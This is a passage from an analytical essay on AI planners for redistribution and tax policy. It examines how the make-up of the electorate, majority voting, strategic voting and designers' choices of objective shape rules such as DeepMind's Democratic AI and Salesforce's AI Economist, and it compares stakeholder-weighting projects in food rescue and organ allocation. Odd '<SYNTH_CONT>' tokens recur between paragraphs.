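| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 6.4 each | 16, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | Liberal egalitarian wins 3–1 |
| 10, 10, 2, 2 | 9.6 each | 16, 16, 3.2, 3.2 | Tie |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | 12.8 each | 16, 16, 16, 3.2 | Libertarian wins 3–1 |

Players with less than the average endowment vote for the liberal egalitarian rule, and players with more vote against it. Votes used to train a planner would split the same way.

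In both of the 3–1 results, each winner gains 3.2 coins and the loser gives up 9.6. With one rich player, the loser gets the same payout as everyone else, but with one poor player, the loser gets 3.2 coins while the others get 16.

In the first group, the head player would probably hold some coins back, but the tail players would still have no reason to change their votes. Even if the head player contributed nothing, the liberal egalitarian rule would pay each tail player 3.2 coins, as much as the libertarian rule does. In the last group, everyone gets back more than they put in, whichever rule is used.

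Koster and colleagues defend the make-up of their groups on the grounds that poorer people are the majority in real economies. This is reasonable for income, since a few very high incomes usually pull the average above what most people earn. But voters may not have the same mix of incomes as the population. In a town of 25 rich people and 75 poor ones, the libertarian rule wins if 20 of the rich and 18 of the poor turn out.

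### How much populations disagree about redistribution

People do not vote only for their own payout, and their views on fairness vary from country to country. The largest experiment on this, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant had no money at stake and made a real decision about two workers, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. The participant could leave the earnings alone, move some of the money or split it equally.

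In one version of the experiment, chance decided who got the $6. In another, the more productive worker earned it. A third also used chance, but half of any money taken from the lucky worker was lost before it reached the other. The researchers measured the inequality that spectators left in place with the Gini index, which here is 0 for an equal split and 1 if one worker keeps everything. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average was 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for productivity and 0.417 for luck with costly redistribution. Merit therefore raised the acceptance of inequality about six times as much as the cost of redistribution did.

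The same article classes about half of the participants as meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck. About 30% were egalitarians, who accept neither, and just under 20% were libertarians, who accept both. If they voted on whether to equalise, about 80% would be in favour when the rich had been lucky, but only about 30% when the rich had done better work. The votes on the AI rule came from a game in which players were rich by luck.

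The choice of countries also matters, and the UK and the USA are a particular pair. A draft of the results that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Across the World*, presented to a workshop ranks the 60 countries from the least inequality left in place to the most:

| | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1st | 9th |
| United Kingdom | 14th | 35th |
| United States | 28th | 57th |
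| China | 60th | 58th |

Most countries had samples of only about a thousand people, split between three versions, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But both countries where DeepMind recruited its players were in the more egalitarian half when luck caused the inequality and in the less egalitarian half when merit did. If players had earned their endowments, the same kind of voters might have supported redistribution much less.

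*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck than people in OECD countries, but less from merit. In its comparison of Norway and the United States, merit raised the Gini index by similar amounts, about 15 points in Norway and 20 in the United States, but Americans accepted more inequality in every version. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians.

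The contrast between Norway and China also appeared in a separate experiment with over 6,000 adults in Norway and Shanghai. Two children had done the same task, but only one had been paid. Urban (2025) reports in *Fair or Unfair?* that the Norwegians were far more willing than the adults in Shanghai to even out the payments. Bertil Tungodden, who worked on both studies, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that researchers could only speculate about why people in China accept so much inequality.

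Groups within one country can also differ widely. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 271 MBA students at Cornell University and compared them with representative samples of Americans.

| Average Gini index left in place | MBA students | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Merit | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The students also cared more about waste than the general public does. Adding a cost to redistribution raised the Gini index of the distributions they chose by 0.21, while studies of the public usually find almost no effect. A planner trained on the votes of future executives would probably redistribute less than one trained on the public's, especially when people had become rich by luck or redistribution was expensive.

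Preuss and colleagues ran the experiment during mandatory classes because people with particular social preferences are more likely to volunteer for surveys. Crowdworkers choose which jobs to accept, so the same problem applies to them. They could be more or less egalitarian than the public, and the DeepMind team could not find out which because it had no personal data. The team's large number of players does not solve this problem, since an unusual sample can differ from its own country's public by 0.14 on the Gini index.

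### Remove the hand-picked rival

The researchers behind Democratic AI chose the liberal egalitarian rule as their planner's opponent in training. In HCMD-zero, Balaguer and colleagues replaced that opponent with copies of the planner itself. The procedure starts from a random payout rule and repeats four steps:

1. Groups of four people play two ten-round games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred. The rule is the same in both games, so any difference comes from how people happened to play.
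2. The researchers use all the data so far to train one model that predicts contributions and another that predicts votes.
3. The planner competes with a copy of itself for the predicted votes and adjusts its rule to win more of them.
4. New people play under the new rule, unless the latest version no longer beats earlier ones in simulation.

The process took seven rounds with 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. The rounds had to be repeated because people changed their behaviour as the rule changed. When predicting contributions in the fourth round, a model trained on only the first two rounds had an error about 23% higher than a model also trained on the later rounds. For a model trained on the first three rounds, the error was about 14% higher.

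The voting model that replaces the hand-written formula learns from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, so its predictions can reflect the coins players keep and what the others receive. The model is linear, and each player's endowment is the same in both games. An extra coin therefore appears to raise the predicted score by the same amount for rich and poor players, but the planner still learned a progressive rule.

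The HCMD-zero study kept the three poorer voters in each group, the crowdsourcing, the equal votes and the requirement to divide the whole fund each round. The researchers also chose the rival for the final test, which was again the liberal egalitarian rule. HCMD-zero won narrowly, but the margin fell just short of statistical significance.

The method also requires people to live under rules that are still being developed, and the first rules are random. This is harmless in a short game but would not be if the rules governed people's pensions. Balaguer and colleagues suggest limiting the planner's options in advance or starting it off in a simulation. Both would bring back some of the designer's judgment that the method was meant to remove.

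### When players test a rule but do not choose its goal

In the later common-resource project, Koster and colleagues themselves set players' total earnings as the planner's goal, instead of training the planner on votes. They recruited 4,952 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, again only from the UK and the USA and without demographic data. They say they do not know whether the planner works better for some groups than others.

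Total earnings don't show who is still taking part. In the first experiment, 60% of games under proportional sharing lasted all 40 rounds, but in none of those were all four players still receiving resources. Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted, and all four players were still active in just over half of those. Players' earnings were also more equal under the planner, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, although the planner had not been rewarded for equality.

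But players later rated the researchers' simple rule above a retrained planner that earned them more. Different groups rated each rule, so players did not choose directly between the two. Still, a team that had trained on popularity might well have stopped at the simple rule.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also starts from a planner's problem, this time in a network where each participant shares resources with their neighbours. The researchers trained a planner to search for good allocations and then condensed its behaviour into simpler rules. In uneven networks, these rules keep participants with few connections out of poverty, reward contributions from those with a moderate number, and redistribute from those with many. If participants voted on such a rule, the result could depend on how many of them were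 in each group, just as the vote in the investment game depends on the number of rich players.

Researchers have also trained AI agents to vote, instead of training the rule. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train voting agents for elections in Aarau, Switzerland, and Toulouse, France. Under both counting methods tested, the agents' votes produced higher satisfaction and less inequality than the residents' actual votes. The agents gave more of their voting tokens to cheaper projects. However, a measure of each voter's share of the spending fell in three of the four tests, so whether the agents did better than the residents depends partly on how one defines fairness.

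### What majority rule does to minorities

Koster and colleagues concede that their method could favour "a majority over a minority group", as elections can. They think the problem is less serious in their game because the minority is the richest player. They also suggest adding protections to the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

Their reply works only when the minority is well off. In the group with endowments of 10, 10, 10 and 2, the minority is the poorest player, and majority rule leaves that player with a fifth of what the others get. The same could happen to people with a disability or to a remote village that is expensive to serve, even in a country where most incomes are below average.

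A protected minimum deals with this. If the rules guaranteed anyone who contributes fully at least half of the average payout, the poor player's payout would double from 3.2 to 6.4 coins. The three rich players would still prefer the libertarian rule, because they would each get about 14.9 coins instead of 12.8. Somebody has to set the minimum before training starts, so this protection depends on the designer's values as well as the votes.

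Tacchetti and colleagues mention the Borda score, which gives each option points based on how highly voters rank it. With three options, a first place could earn two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose 60 people rank three rules in the order A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins by simple majority, although it is the rule 40 people like least. Under the Borda score, B wins by 140 points to 120 because nobody ranks it last.

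Borda scoring helps a minority only if the minority is large enough and a compromise is on the ballot. With two options, it gives the same result as a majority vote. Adding a halfway rule to the ballot for the 10, 10, 10 and 2 group would not help the poor player, because the libertarian rule would still win with six points, against four for the halfway rule and two for the liberal egalitarian rule.

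Participatory budgeting has a method that works for smaller minorities when there are many separate things to fund. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* compares greedy counting, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, with equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Suppose 100 voters have $100,000 to spend on projects that cost $10,000 each, and 60 of them support ten projects while the other 40 support ten different ones. Greedy counting funds all ten of the majority's projects, while equal shares funds six of the majority's and four of the minority's.

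Democratic AI included a mild protection of this kind. After each group voted, the researchers drew its final rule by lottery, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the vote. If the 10, 10, 10 and 2 group voted 3–1 for the libertarian rule, the poor player would still have a one-in-four chance of getting the liberal egalitarian rule, and an average payout of 5.6 coins instead of 3.2. The lottery protected players during the experiment, but the planner's reward counted only predicted votes.

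Tacchetti and colleagues also suggest choosing stakeholders carefully or selecting representatives by lot. Either would improve the electorate, but the majority in a representative sample would still outvote minorities if votes were counted the same way.

### Voters who know they are training data

Koster and colleagues say their lottery left "no opportunity to vote strategically", which is correct within a session. Each vote raised the chance of playing under the chosen rule by 25 percentage points, so players could only hurt themselves by voting for the rule they liked less.

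If people expect to live under the rule that their votes will train, their incentives change, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that they may try to sway the result. Suppose a tail player earns 40 coins in one game and 44 in another, but the head player does much worse in the first. A tail player who cares only about the next few rounds votes for the second game. One who wants the planner to learn to be harsh on rich players might vote for the first, accepting a small loss now for a larger gain later.

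People can also influence the planner through how they play. Rich players who expect to live under the final rule could stop contributing whenever they get back less than they put in. The simulated players would learn to do the same, and the planner would have to offer rich players more to keep the fund going. This strategy would look exactly like honest reluctance to contribute in the data. Poor players have less power to do this, because withholding 2 coins hardly affects the fund.

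Ranked ballots also let voters manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. In the Borda example, the 60 supporters of A could pretend to like B least and rank the rules A, C, B. A would then win with 120 points to C's 100 and B's 80. A model trained on those ballots would also learn, wrongly, that most people dislike B, the compromise.

A designer can less safely treat votes as honest reports of what people want when more depends on the result. Crowdworkers in a single session have little reason to vote strategically, and one person among 1,656 has little effect. A government that trained a real tax policy this way would face a harder problem, because taxpayers would know what was at stake and industry associations could organise their members.

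### Recount the votes with another electorate

DeepMind has released the data from its main experiments, so a reviewer can separate the votes of head and tail players and recount them in different proportions. If *s* is the share of rich voters, then

overall support = *s* × (support among the rich) + (1 − *s*) × (support among the poor)

Suppose 30% of head players (the rich voters) and 62% of tail players support a rule. The rule gets 54% of the vote and wins if there is one head player for every three tail players, but it gets 46% and loses if the two groups are equal in size. It loses whenever head players make up more than 37.5% of the electorate, and a designer should report that threshold next to the overall result.

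A recount assumes that people would play and vote the same way in a different group. They might not, because a head player grouped with two other rich players faces different payouts from one who is the only rich player. To test that, the researchers would have to recruit new groups with those proportions. They should let some players earn their larger endowments, record enough about the voters to compare them with the public, and put rules proposed by critics of the design on the ballot. If the AI rule loses in some of these groups, retraining it on them would show how much of the original rule depended on who voted.

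## Test the claim that the design is neutral

Researchers on both of the best-known projects have described their methods as a way to keep politics or personal bias out of economic design. Alex Trott, a member of the AI Economist team, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that it would be amazing to make tax policy "less political and more data driven". Socher and Zheng (2020) wrote in *AI Economist* that bias can influence policymaking, often at the expense of those who most need help, and that tools based on simulation and data could lead to more equitable policies.

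### The claims and the cautions

Both teams also published cautions, often in the same document as the claim.

| Who wrote it | Claim | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2020 paper | Once someone has chosen a welfare function, the planner needs no "prior economic knowledge" | Welfare weights "encode a social choice" |
| Zheng and colleagues, call for collaborators | The system can "reduce ideological bias" and "objectively automate policy design and evaluation" | Simulations should fit "social and ethical values" |
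| Salesforce, 2022 announcement | "AI does it better" | "the AI system doesn't set the goal" |
| Koster and colleagues, 2022 paper | Votes relieve researchers of "choosing a domain-specific objective" | Carrying out policy should stay with elected representatives |

Neither team hid the fact that people set the goal, but readers can easily lose sight of it. The article that quoted Trott, republished by Technology Times, called the AI tax policy "16% fairer" than the academic baseline. The 16% was a gain in the product of equality and productivity, so the journalist treated the researchers' objective as a definition of fairness. In its 2022 announcement, Salesforce described the planner's other objective as the sum of all agents' utility and left out the weights that favour low earners. The consultants who reviewed the pandemic model for Salesforce had warned that policymakers might rely on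 press coverage of the research.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

People use "neutral" in at least four ways, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free of human values | Designers with different values would end up with the same rule | Changing a value judgment changes the rule |
| Open to any objective | Users can enter rival objectives, and the program does about equally well on each | Users cannot enter some objectives, or the program pursues them badly |
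| Blind to identity | If two people swap places, their payouts swap too | A person's name or group changes the payout |
| Acceptable to people who disagree | Every side approves at a similar, high rate | One side approves and another does not |

The AI Economist's tax schedules are not free of human values. With ten agents, the planner learned different rates for its two objectives.

The method comes much closer to accepting any objective, since it can train on anything someone can write as a single number. However, the planner must use one tax schedule for everyone and cannot observe how much labour each agent does. Suppose a designer believes that someone who earned 50 coins through long hours should pay less tax than someone who earned 50 coins quickly. The designer can make the reward count labour, but the planner's schedule still cannot tax the two people differently. Real governments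 have a similar problem, because they can observe incomes more easily than effort.

The DeepMind team made its planner blind to identity, so it treats a player's contribution the same way whether that person is player 1 or player 4. This rules out favouritism towards particular players but still allows almost any division of the money. A rule that gave the whole fund to whoever had the largest endowment would also be blind to identity. So would equality times productivity, which gives the richest agent's income no weight, whoever that agent is.

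Acceptability to people who disagree is a different standard from winning a majority. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) applies a standard of this kind to AI systems' answers. To see how it would work for an economic rule, imagine a town with 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing voters:

| | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80% | 10% | 59% |
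| Rule B | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A planner trained to maximise approval would choose rule A, although rule B is more neutral in this sense. The level of approval also matters, because a rule that only 10% of each side liked would be balanced but hardly acceptable. The DeepMind team could compare the votes of head and tail players, but not those of left-wing and right-wing voters, because it had collected no personal information.

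### From an open method to a neutral tax

Taken together, the claims about the AI Economist suggest an argument, though nobody on the team sets it out in this form:

1. The method accepts any objective.
2. The program has no stake in the result.
3. The program finds the tax rates by search, and nobody assumes them in advance.
4. Therefore the tax schedule is neutral.

The premise that the method can serve any objective is roughly true, but each schedule it produces still favors a particular objective.

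The planner also has no stake in the outcome. It pays no tax and has no donors, which is an advantage over some legislators. But the people who set its reward may have a stake, and the planner will optimise whatever reward they choose. Suppose a group of very high earners commissions a tax planner and sets it to maximise total income. In the earlier example with three tax policies, it would recommend no tax, which is also the best policy for the richest person.

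The premise about search is true of the tax rates, but Socher and Zheng go further and write that the method uses "zero prior world knowledge or modeling assumptions" and learns from observable data alone. A reinforcement learning method is called model-free if the learner is not given the equations that govern its environment and has to learn from the results of its actions. Someone could learn chess this way, by trying moves and finding out which ones are illegal, but chess would still have rules. Likewise, all the AI planner's data come from an economy whose rules the researchers wrote.

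Its rules include the agents' goal, which Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* describes as a mix of relaxation and earning money. In an interview with Zheng and colleagues Salesforce published in 2020, Socher said David Parkes "showed us that some of our assumptions were too simplistic". The team therefore knew it was making assumptions about the economy, even though it did not give the planner any.

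The three premises support the narrower conclusion that this schedule scored higher than the schedules it was compared with, given this objective, these simulated people and these possible taxes. A libertarian who objects to taxing earnings and an egalitarian who wants much higher taxes can both accept this conclusion.

Anyone who turns the result into a recommendation assumes that the objective is right and that real people would respond as the simulated ones did. Training cannot establish either assumption. Doyne Farmer, an economist at Oxford, doubted that the tool would be useful soon, telling MIT Technology Review that "the real world is way too complicated".

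### The defence of conditional advice

A defender can accept all this and reply that economists normally offer conditional advice. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins argued that economics is neutral between ends. Economists can work out what people would have to give up for a goal and whether it conflicts with other goals, but they cannot show that it is worth pursuing. Robbins also denied that science could show that an extra coin gives one person more satisfaction than it gives another. By this standard, the welfare weights in a tax planner's reward must come from outside economics.

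Similarly, according to a University of North Carolina commentary on US tax reform, science can in theory identify the best tax for a given objective function but cannot supply the function. The choice between a 21% and a 28% corporate tax rate therefore depends partly on how one values equity against efficiency.

Separating the two questions lets politicians who disagree about a tax rate find out whether they disagree about how people will respond or about whose gains matter most. In their call for collaborators, Zheng and colleagues hoped that a flexible objective would focus discussion on policy goals and constraints.

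The simulation can also help people who reject its objective. Blake LeBaron of Brandeis University, who has used neural networks to model financial markets, doubted that a simulation with only four agents could yield deep insights. But LeBaron thought policymakers could use the AI Economist to check other models, because different results might reveal something those models had left out.

### Values in the assumptions and measures

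Some philosophers of science reply that researchers cannot keep values out of the factual part either. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) draws on this literature to discuss whether algorithms can be neutral.

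The earlier flat tax example shows how the problem arises. A designer keen to redistribute (*g* = 0.6) would choose a rate of 67% if the elasticity was 0.2 and 50% if it was 0.4. Suppose the evidence does not settle which elasticity is correct. Suppose also that each person's income is proportional to the share they keep after tax raised to the power of the elasticity.

| | True elasticity 0.2 | True elasticity 0.4 |
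|---|---|---|
| Designer chooses 67% | Best rate | Total income is 15% lower than at 50% |
| Designer chooses 50% | Transfers are 19% smaller than at 67% | Best rate |

A designer who worries more about lost output has a reason to assume 0.4, and one who worries more about people who depend on transfers has a reason to assume 0.2. Either number would appear in the simulation as a fact about behaviour, so a reviewer who read only the objective function would miss the value judgment behind the assumption.

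In 1956, Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner, arguing that scientists can report how likely each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A tax designer could likewise publish a schedule for each of the two elasticities, with the evidence for each.

Testing every plausible value works well when one or two settings are uncertain, but a large simulation has many more. Ten uncertain settings with two plausible values each would give 1,024 versions of the economy, and the 2022 planner trained for a billion steps in just one. The team would have to choose which versions to run, and that choice can also reflect its values. Designers can still greatly reduce the problem by testing the settings that matter most.

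Measures carry values as well. Zheng and colleagues told potential collaborators that they would judge policies by "objective quantitative metrics", including GDP and the Gini index. These measures are objective in the sense that any two people who start from the same incomes will calculate the same number, but someone still has to decide which measure to use. Suppose two policies divide 100 coins among four people:

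| Policy | Incomes | Gini index | Poorest person's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 0.15 | 10 |
| B | 16, 16, 16, 52 | 0.27 | 16 |

Policy A is more equal by the Gini index, but the poorest person is better off under policy B. Both calculations are correct, but they don't determine which measure a designer should use.

The choice of measure can also affect which policies researchers report. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tried dividing all income equally among the agents. This produced almost perfect equality but very low productivity, so it did much worse on their social measures. They mentioned the experiment in a footnote and left out the results. A reader who cared mainly about equality might have considered it the most interesting policy in the study.

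### Who chose the objective, and who can object

Even good conditional advice causes trouble when nobody with the authority to choose the objective has chosen it. In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) examines how human economists helped redesign the algorithm that assigns children to Boston's public schools. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate theory of justice into practice, and that the design's objective can differ from the goals of the policymakers who commissioned it.

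Boston adopted a new algorithm in 2005 that let parents rank schools honestly without harming their children's chances. Suppose two children want the last place at a good school. Maya lives across the street, and Leo lives in a distant neighbourhood with no good schools. Maya gets the place if the city gives priority to nearby children, and Leo gets it if the city gives priority to children from neighbourhoods without good schools. The algorithm makes honest ranking the best strategy under either rule, so its main technical advantage doesn't determine who should get the place.

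Hitzig warns that mechanism design may make it harder to criticise a policy on moral grounds, and so can act as a "technology of depoliticization". An AI tax planner could have the same effect if officials answered every complaint about a tax rate by saying it came from the optimiser. Socher seems to have seen this danger. He told MIT Technology Review that anyone who uses AI to recommend higher or lower taxes for certain people had "better be able to say why".

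Social policy has precedents. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, traces harm from public-sector algorithms partly to an infatuation with the idea that AI can "bypass messy political questions". It also blames biased data and the exclusionary policies the algorithms served. In such cases, making a decision look less political can protect one side's choice from challenge.

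Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, explains why some disagreement is unavoidable. An AI system maximises one measurable objective, but people's objectives differ and often conflict, so its decisions almost always produce winners and losers. Anyone who calls the result good for society has to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. On this account, a tax or payout rule cannot be free of human values, although its makers can disclose the weights they use.

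Kasy's framework contains value judgments of its own. It judges society by combining the welfare of each individual, and Kasy acknowledges that some views of justice do not fit this approach. For example, someone who believes that people have a right to what they earn may reject a tax even if it raises combined welfare.

In *Ethics and Market Design*, Li (2017) argues that market designers should not rely wholly on preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Li proposes "informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions". A tax designer could apply this by reporting how each tax schedule affects total income, the poorest person's income, and the share of earnings people keep. Egalitarians and libertarians could then both find the facts that matter to them, without the designer choosing between their positions.

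This comes closer to a neutrality that people who disagree could accept, but someone still has to decide which ethical positions are reasonable. For example, a designer who thinks it unreasonable to object to all income tax may see no need to report how much each schedule takes from people's earnings.

### Do votes remove the researchers' bias?

Koster and colleagues tried to avoid choosing among ethical positions at all. Instead of giving the planner values that researchers believed people held, they trained it to win votes. If their method makes the result neutral, the argument would be:

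1. The planner learns to produce rules that people vote for.
2. Voters decide for themselves which rule they prefer.
3. Therefore the values in the rule come from the voters, and the researchers' biases are gone.

Majority voting between two options has a strong claim to neutrality. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only counting method that always gives a result (which may be a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Someone who counts votes this way cannot favour the rule they prefer.

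But counting votes fairly does not correct for the researchers' choices in Democratic AI. May's theorem takes the voters and the two options as given, and the researchers chose both. They also wrote the voting model used in training and made three of the four players poorer in every unequal group.

Koster and colleagues claim that using votes relieves researchers of choosing a domain-specific objective. This is largely true, and it is a more limited claim than saying that bias is gone. Nobody on the team had to decide how many coins of total income a given increase in equality was worth. HCMD-zero produced a similar rule, which also suggests that the hand-written voting formula did not determine the outcome.

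As a defender could point out, somebody has to decide who votes and what is on the ballot in every election, and that doesn't make elections worthless. But laws govern these decisions in public elections, and people who lose can challenge them in court or campaign to change them. The players in Democratic AI had no way to challenge the set-up. They didn't need one in a short online game, but taxpayers would if a government used the method for real policy. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues include a final stage in which people interpret the AI's rule and study its economic effects, and they say people should keep the final decision about using it.

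The votes may also have only partly reflected players' values. Players learned each payout rule by playing ten rounds under it, and nobody described it to them. Koster and colleagues ask whether people would have responded differently if given a verbal explanation.

One feedback result strengthens this doubt. Players rated the AI rule "more transparent and predictable" than strict egalitarian sharing, which gives everyone an equal share. Koster and colleagues call this "perhaps" incongruous. Players may have found equal shares hard to predict because the amount depended on what others contributed. They may also have rated the AI rule higher because it had paid them well. If so, their votes are better evidence of which results they liked than of what they considered fair.

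Researchers could test this by describing the rules to new participants and asking them to vote for one before they know whether they will be rich or poor. The participants would then play under each rule and vote again. If most chose the same rule both times, the claim that the rule's values came from the voters would be much stronger.

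## Choose the objective openly and record it

The people who live under a tax or payout rule can have a say in the values built into it. Instead of leaving the objective to researchers, a government could let elected officials set it, ask the people affected how they weigh competing goals, or have citizens deliberate about it. It could also find the best rule for each of several objectives and publish the trade-offs.

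### Elected officials need to see the trade-offs

Elected officials have a strong claim to choose the objective, because they already set taxes and voters can remove them. But they seldom state their objectives in numbers. A minister who promises to help the poor without hurting growth leaves the engineers to decide how much growth to give up. Officials can also overlook things that matter to the people affected. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for setting school start times in Boston. Policymakers and developers wanted it to reduce racial disparities, but they neglected other local needs, and the city dropped the program after the community objected.

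Publishing the trade-offs makes the officials' choice easier. In the earlier example, no tax, the moderate tax and the heavy tax gave total incomes of 180, 170 and 120, and left the poorest person with 10, 20 and 24. Suppose the objective is total income plus *k* times the poorest person's income:

| Value of *k* | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No tax |
| Between 1 and 12.5 | Moderate tax |
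| Above 12.5 | Heavy tax |

Officials who see this table don't have to agree on an exact *k*. One who would choose 2 and one who would choose 10 both want the moderate tax.

However, the designers still decide which goals and policies to include, and the number of combinations grows quickly as goals are added. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a study of energy supply, covers eleven objectives. Giving each one a low, medium or high weight would produce 177,147 combinations, too many for anyone to read. The study's eleven stakeholders gave very different weights, especially to economic performance, environmental sustainability and security of supply. Asking people for their weights first shows which combinations are worth publishing.

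### Letting donors, drivers and charities set the weights

Lee and colleagues tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers driving time, but it favours wealthier areas, where there are more donors.

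Over a year, staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors built 23 models of how to choose who receives each donation. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed the project, ten said the learned model represented them better and five chose their own rule. For each donation, all the models rank the possible recipients, the Borda score combines the rankings, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

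The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. *WeBuildAI* gives the average shares they proposed, from which we can work out the influence of each model:

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One employee therefore had as much influence as five recipient organisations. Nearly all participants wanted the staff to have the most weight because the staff knew the whole operation. With equal votes, the staff's share would have been 13%.

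The researchers then ran the combined rule on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index of donations per organisation, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 42, compared with 68 for the staff's own choices. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip became slightly shorter. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so departing from the staff's habits was enough to spread the food more evenly, without drawing on anyone's values. Sending more food to poor areas depended on the participants' weights, because a random choice takes no account of poverty.

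The researchers made several decisions themselves. They chose the factors from those people had mentioned in earlier interviews, left out the type of organisation in case it triggered prejudice, and proposed the Borda score. They also decided who counted as a stakeholder. The people who eat the food had no vote, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

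The form of the questions also influenced the answers. When one employee compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave priority to travel time. When she wrote a scoring rule, she favoured poor areas. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical. A designer who had used only one method would not have known that her priorities changed with the method.

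### From individual patients to the whole system

Kidney exchanges let patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 100 online workers which facts about patients should affect priority. They kept the three most popular kinds: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 workers then saw every possible pair of eight invented patients, 28 pairs in all, and chose one patient from each. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of their comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6%.

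To turn these choices into numbers, the researchers gave each profile a score *p* so that

probability of choosing patient A over patient B = *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B)

The healthy young patient has a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission has a score of 0.236, so the formula predicts that people will choose the healthy one 81% of the time. But the score measures how often people prefer a patient, not how much more they value that patient's life. If an exchange added up the scores, one healthy young patient would count for slightly more than four with cancer in remission, even though nobody asked the participants about that trade.

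Freedman and colleagues avoided this by maximising the number of transplants first and using the scores only to break ties. In their simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but with them, patients with the best profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Scores that were nearly equal but in the same order produced much the same result, so the exact numbers hardly mattered as long as they preserved the public's ranking.

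The researchers, not the public, decided to put the number of transplants first. They also reduced age to a choice between 30 and 70. Their first survey had mentioned age as an example, which they acknowledge probably made age more popular. They say a real exchange would need medical experts and representatives of patients, donors and hospital staff.

A newer study asks people about results for the whole system instead of individual patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that choosing between patients confuses means with ends. They showed 26 people from academic communities pairs of possible outcomes for US heart transplants, and needed about 40 comparisons per person to estimate their weights. The averages were:

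| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 |

The researchers trained a planner on the objective formed by these weights. In a simulation based on 2019 data, its policy scored 95% of what perfect foresight would have achieved, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But a simple rule that always picked the patient with the most years of life to gain scored 92%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the other five weights. Those weights mainly helped disadvantaged patients. Compared with the simple rule, the planner raised the transplant rate for patients from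 disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%, while the gain per heart fell only from 10.21 to 10.10 years.

Respondents also disagreed more than the average suggests. The weight on patients who are hard to match biologically had a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than its mean, so a few respondents must have given these patients far more weight than the rest did. A sample of 26 academics can't show whether patients on the waiting list would agree with either group.

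### Deliberation with language models

Surveys mostly record what people think on their own, whereas deliberation lets them hear other people's reasons first. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how public consultations helped rewrite the rules for the US kidney waiting list. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years.

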